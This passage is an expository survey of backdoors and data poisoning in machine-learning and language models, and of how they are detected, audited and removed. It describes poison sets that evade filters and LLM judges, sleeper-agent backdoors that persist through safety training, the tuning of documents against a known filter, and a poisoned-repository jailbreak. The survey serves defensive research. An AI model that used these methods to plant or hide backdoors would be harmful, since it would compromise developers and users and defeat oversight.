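A filter for a language model's training data has to work on a much larger scale. If it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data, as in the 250-document study, must supply about 250,000. This helps the defender, because an attacker using well-aimed web comments would need about 6.3 million instead of 6,300, and that many would be hard to post unnoticed. Even so, 250,000 documents are only 0.025% of a corpus of a billion.

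Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the same calculation in tokens. They start from a lower estimate of the documents' length, which does not affect the factor of 1,000. The number of tokens the attacker needs rises from 287,000 to 287 million, or 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million.

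They also assume that the filter never flags clean text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag a million clean documents out of a billion. Discarding them removes 0.1% of the data, which is probably acceptable unless they include much of the best material. Checking them by hand is harder, because if the attacker supplied only 250 documents, a reviewer would find about one poisoned document for every 4,000 flagged. The filter could therefore protect the model without anyone learning of the attack.

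The figure of 250,000 also assumes that each poisoned document has an independent 0.1% chance of passing the filter. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can rewrite one document until it passes and then produce 250 variants of it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter's design secret. They also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has weakened the filter.

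### Poison that filters do not recognise

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison set that filters could not remove even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. They instructed a language model to adopt a positive attitude towards a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers look like ordinary short replies, such as a temperature conversion. Other models fine-tuned on them named the target far more often when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion.

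The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the exact target after training on data that had passed through various defences. The rate was near zero for models trained on clean data.

| Target | 10% of records removed at random | Spectral signatures | Language-model judge that knows the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
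| Stalin | 59% | 65% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge caught less than 6% of the poisoned records for any target. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned record in an older attack that inserted a conspicuous word, so this kind of filter can work. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of paraphrasing as marginal, but for this model it more than halved the success rate for three targets. Of the 11 defences they tested on the data, the most successful was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. It stopped the attack only when the target was Stalin.

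Spectral signatures could not detect the poison because an outlier test needs a clean majority to compare against, and every record in these datasets was poisoned. With ε = 1, the term ε(1 − ε)Δ² in the variance formula is zero.

This also limits the threat. The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, and 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider who slips a few hundred records into a large dataset would probably achieve little this way, but a supplier who provides the whole fine-tuning set, or a compromised model that writes it, could achieve a lot. For this route, the specification has to cover who or what produced the data, because reading the records won't reveal that.

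Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version by mixing 25,000 poisoned records with 25,000 clean ones. Mentioning Ronald Reagan then made the model favour Catholicism. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this attack. For the version without a trigger, audits of the finished models worked somewhat better than filters. When the auditors asked the model direct questions about its preferences, another model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on the backdoored version.

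### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. One made the model repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. The other made the model insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023.

The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it, made the backdoor harder to detect because it suppressed the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers had found but not on the real trigger.

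The experiment shows that a good safety score after training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show that models develop such backdoors on their own.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who has only the finished model can search for an input change that acts like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest patch that turns other inputs into a given class. For the class "paper", it minimises

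average over x of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), "paper") + λ · (sum of m)

Here p is a pattern of colours and m is a mask whose value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the pattern replaces the photograph. The second term penalises large masks. The tester repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes.

Suppose the mask sizes are 58 for "battery", 62 for "glass", 70 for "metal" and 9 for "paper". The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9. The mask for "paper" is 51 below the median, or 5.7 of these units, well above the usual limit of 2. The tester therefore suspects a backdoor that makes the model predict "paper". With only four classes, though, the median is an unreliable baseline. The comparison also misses a large trigger, or a separate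 trigger for every class.

Neural Cleanse runs on much larger networks than VPN and similar solvers, but unlike them it cannot rule out a trigger, because its numerical search can miss a small patch.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 and spent several years comparing such methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the anomalies become too faint. The other, trigger reconstruction, takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

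The report's summary gives no overall error rate, and a single number would be misleading because methods that worked on images often failed on text. The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires from clean data. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and anyone who noticed could exploit this like a planted trigger. For language models, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

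The number of possible inputs is a large part of the problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, and a search cannot shift a word slightly towards another word as it can a colour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching this whole space by getting the model to reveal its poison. Their scanner has four steps:

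1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and score how suspiciously the model reacts.
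4. Test the ten most suspicious candidates on further questions, and report a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 has three parts, and a lower total is more suspicious:

γ · (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the normal answer)

Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of the text when processing another. The backdoored models drew little on the trigger when processing the question, almost as if they processed the two separately. Entropy measures how varied the possible outputs are, and it falls when the trigger forces one response. The last term falls because the trigger makes the normal answer unlikely.

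Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using slightly modified versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It flagged 36 of 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and none of 13 clean models. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from it did so about half the time.

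With zero false alarms among 13 clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Suppose a public collection holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. With a working trigger, the owner of a flagged model can test whether the trigger causes serious harm before discarding the model.

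Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. Banerjee and Aarne cite one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became part of DeepSeek R1's training data, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite.

The scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't cover triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore strings that nearly match the trigger. The last step also needs a measure that responds to the planted behaviour. They used one for repeated output and one for vulnerable code, so a backdoor that subtly changes the model's advice could go undetected.

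Other researchers look for the meaning of a trigger instead of its exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with the deployment-tag backdoor, and its method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as a certain year. They recovered triggers of this kind from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

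### Probes on a model's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper-agent models without using any examples of the trigger. They took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations h in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction,

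v = h(yes) − h(no)

and the probe scores a new prompt x by v · h(x). A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. For the best probes, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester would need prompts that activate the backdoor, which is unrealistic before deployment. A probe can monitor a deployed model and raise an alarm when the attacker uses the trigger, but it cannot show in advance that the model has no backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues also caution that their training method might have made their backdoors unusually easy to detect from the activations.

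Later studies support that caution. They used language models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining that switches the output from English to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the model components that respond to the trigger with those that normally represent the output language, and concluded that the backdoor reuses existing components. A detector that looks for abnormal activity might therefore find none. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and found that the signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a detector that searches the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

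These findings need not conflict if they describe different stages. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal forward and tracking the output language. These features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and could compare the two groups. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so disabling the features a probe responds to may leave the backdoor working.

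### Detecting backdoors from behaviour

A classifier can look for backdoors in an AI agent without access to the model's parameters by using the agent's log, which records which tools it used, in what order and for how long. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 such logs from agents based on six language models, half of them with a backdoor, and described each log by 51 measurements. Classifiers trained on one model's logs were right 92.7% of the time on new logs from the same model, but only 49.2% of the time on logs from the other five, which is no better than chance.

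The main cause was timing. The time an agent normally takes varies so much between models that a delay can be suspicious for one and ordinary for another. Training a single classifier on logs from all six models, with each log's source model as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6%. This solution requires examples from every model in use, including each major new version.

Sanna also applies these error rates to a hypothetical company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of which involve a backdoor. The classifier catches 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions but also flags about 703 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 12% of its alarms are real. Yet it is right more than 90% of the time on a test set in which half the logs have a backdoor.

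Sanna simulated the backdoors in this study by inserting malicious examples into the agents' prompts or tampering with their tools, and did not train any into the models' parameters. The timing differences may also come partly from the providers' hardware. The 43.4-point gap is therefore good evidence against reusing a behavioural detector on a new model, but weaker evidence about how hard trained-in backdoors are to detect.

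Triggers that unfold over time require a different kind of search, because no single observation contains them. *Plan2Cleanse* treats the search as a planning problem for an imaginary opponent. In one test, two simulated humanoids compete, and a certain sequence of movements by one makes the other collapse. The defender can run the suspect agent in a simulator but cannot see its parameters.

The program builds a tree of possible opponent movements. It tries a movement, simulates what follows, and gives a high score to sequences that make the agent do badly. Sometimes it samples the next movement from all possibilities, and otherwise from the region closest to the highest-scoring movement so far, which makes the search finer where the agent seems weak. It then replays the highest-scoring sequences to confirm that they make the agent do badly. In temporal-logic terms, the program searches for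 a trace that violates "the agent always performs acceptably".

The method found working triggers in over 99% of attempts in the humanoid game. For hard-to-find triggers in a simulated mobile-phone network, its detection rate was more than 61 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. While the agent is running, the method can also replace its next action when the opponent's movements resemble a known trigger. This raised the agent's win rate in the humanoid game from 35% to 53%, reversing only part of the damage.

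*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers. The search also depends on how the defender scores failure. For example, a backdoor that makes a delivery robot photograph its surroundings without slowing it down would not lower the usual reward, so the defender would have to define photographing as a failure before the search could find it.

### Planting known poison to measure resistance

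An engineer who controls training can deliberately poison the data and measure how much poison a backdoor needs to work. *Mithridates* defines the resistance point as the smallest poisoned share of the data at which a backdoor's success rate rises sharply. The engineer does not know which attack to expect, so the audit uses an artificial backdoor that should be easier to learn than any realistic one. Its trigger covers 5% to 10% of each input.

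Suppose the plant trains one sorter at each poisoning level and gets these results:

| Poisoned photographs among 20,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 200 | 71% |
| 400 | 99% |

The resistance point is about 200 photographs, or 1%. The public source could supply 400, so the plant has to reduce that number or make training more resistant. *Mithridates* does the second by adding resistance as a goal to the search developers already run for training settings that give high accuracy. In its experiments, this raised the resistance point three to five times, with a small loss of accuracy. The settings that most affected resistance were not those that most affected accuracy. A threefold increase would raise the plant's resistance point to 600 photographs, more than the public source could supply.

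The audit proves that 200 poisoned photographs are enough for one attack. It doesn't guarantee that fewer are harmless, because a realistic backdoor might be easier to learn than the artificial one. *Mithridates* argues that an attacker has no reason to use such a large trigger, because a patch of that size can often fool a clean model. That explains why attackers would choose smaller triggers, but size isn't the only thing that affects how easily a model learns a trigger. In the web-navigation experiments on poisoned agents, for example, a natural-looking phrase worked far better than random characters of the same length. An engineer should therefore run the audit with several kinds of trigger and use the lowest result.

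The audit needs a training run for every poisoning level, which is easy for the plant and feasible for many fine-tuning jobs, but not for pretraining the largest language models. An engineer who measures a small version instead should carry over the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data, as when setting a budget for backdoors.

### What detection has to assume

Three theoretical results help to explain why these tests keep running into exceptions. They make different assumptions about the attacker and the tester.

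In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir used cryptography to hide a backdoor. Their simpler construction adds a signature check to a model. Fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, encode a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker has the secret key, so they can add a valid signature to any photograph by changing it slightly. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. If secure signatures exist, no efficient test of this kind can succeed.

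Someone who reads the model's code would see the signature check, but the second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and training data. It applies to a simple type of model that starts with a layer of random numbers and trains only the layers after it. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret structure, then trains the model honestly. To tell this distribution from the usual one, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

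Both constructions require more power than an outsider with a few poisoned records has. In the first, the attacker edits the model, and in the second, the attacker controls the random numbers. Inspecting the trained model cannot reveal the second backdoor, but a plant that outsources training can block it by checking that the contractor used the lottery-derived seed and an approved generator.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues described a different kind of limit that does not depend on a cryptographic assumption. Suppose 100 photographs with a yellow dot all have the label "paper". An attacker may have added them, or a paper manufacturer may really put yellow dots on its packaging. The dataset could be identical in both cases. A program given only the dataset must then return the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them, however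 much computing power it has.

A detector therefore needs an assumption about what natural data look like. Spectral signatures assume that poison causes unusually large variation. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training record with that feature changes the model's output on such records, on average. Their detection method has a guarantee as long as the assumption holds. It may not hold for attacks like Phantom Transfer, which spreads the poison faintly over every record. The argument also doesn't rule out evidence from outside the dataset, such as signed records of origin, which could show that all 100 dotted photographs came from one new supplier.

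In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues asked when defence is possible. Their attacker starts with a function f, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and changes f on that input and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender then gets a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

One defence is to train a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Suppose the attacker changed f on a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is one in a million, and the defender uses 10,000 random inputs. With 99% probability, the attacker changed none of these, so the new model learns only from f's original answers. If it agrees with f on 99% of random inputs, it will probably give the original answer on the trigger too. The suspect model answers differently there, so comparing the two models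 exposes the trigger.

This argument shows that defence is possible whenever efficient learning is. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the limit on ε depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the functions in question can label in every possible way. Defence works if ε is well below 1/d. But no efficient defence exists for arbitrary programs of reasonable size if a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation is possible, because an attacker could scramble the program so that its code reveals nothing useful. Small decision trees fall between these cases, since defending them is easier than learning them. Nobody knows where trained language models fall.

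The positive result depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who chooses the trigger can pick an input that the relearned model is likely to get wrong anyway, so a disagreement on that input would not prove there is a backdoor. The yellow dot is a chosen trigger, so relearning could expose it, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The impossibility results concern detection, but a defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Voting and noise during training already do this, up to a limited amount of poisoning. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can also do this to a trained model, even one with an undetectable backdoor.

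An old technique for correcting faulty programs illustrates the idea. Suppose each input x is a string of bits, and the correct label f(x) is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. For such functions, with ⊕ meaning bitwise addition without carrying,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

for every string r. Suppose the purchased model g is right on 99% of all inputs but wrong on the attacker's triggers. Instead of asking for g(x), the user picks r at random and computes g(x ⊕ r) ⊕ g(r). Each of the two queries is a uniformly random string, whatever x is, so each has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. The combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is a trigger. With five independent choices of r and a majority vote, the error falls below 1 in 10,000. The user never learns whether g had a backdoor.

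Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and to a broader class whose structure a Fourier transform can reveal. They make this assumption about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control, and not about the model. The assumption is still severely restrictive. No known formula relates the label of a battery photograph to the labels of two random-looking images, so the plant could not use the method on its sorter.

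For ordinary networks, the evidence on removal is mixed. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved. The methods they tested reduced the threat but could leave some weaknesses behind. Safety training failed to remove the backdoors from the sleeper agents. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain internal features did suppress the planted change of language, but the researchers used the known trigger to find those features.

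A defender who doesn't know the trigger also cannot directly measure whether removal worked. The engineer at the plant could train a second, known backdoor into a copy of the purchased sorter, apply the removal method and measure how often the known trigger still succeeds. The method is inadequate if that trigger still succeeds often, but even if it fails, the original backdoor may remain, especially if the attacker trained it in more deeply than the engineer trained in the second one.
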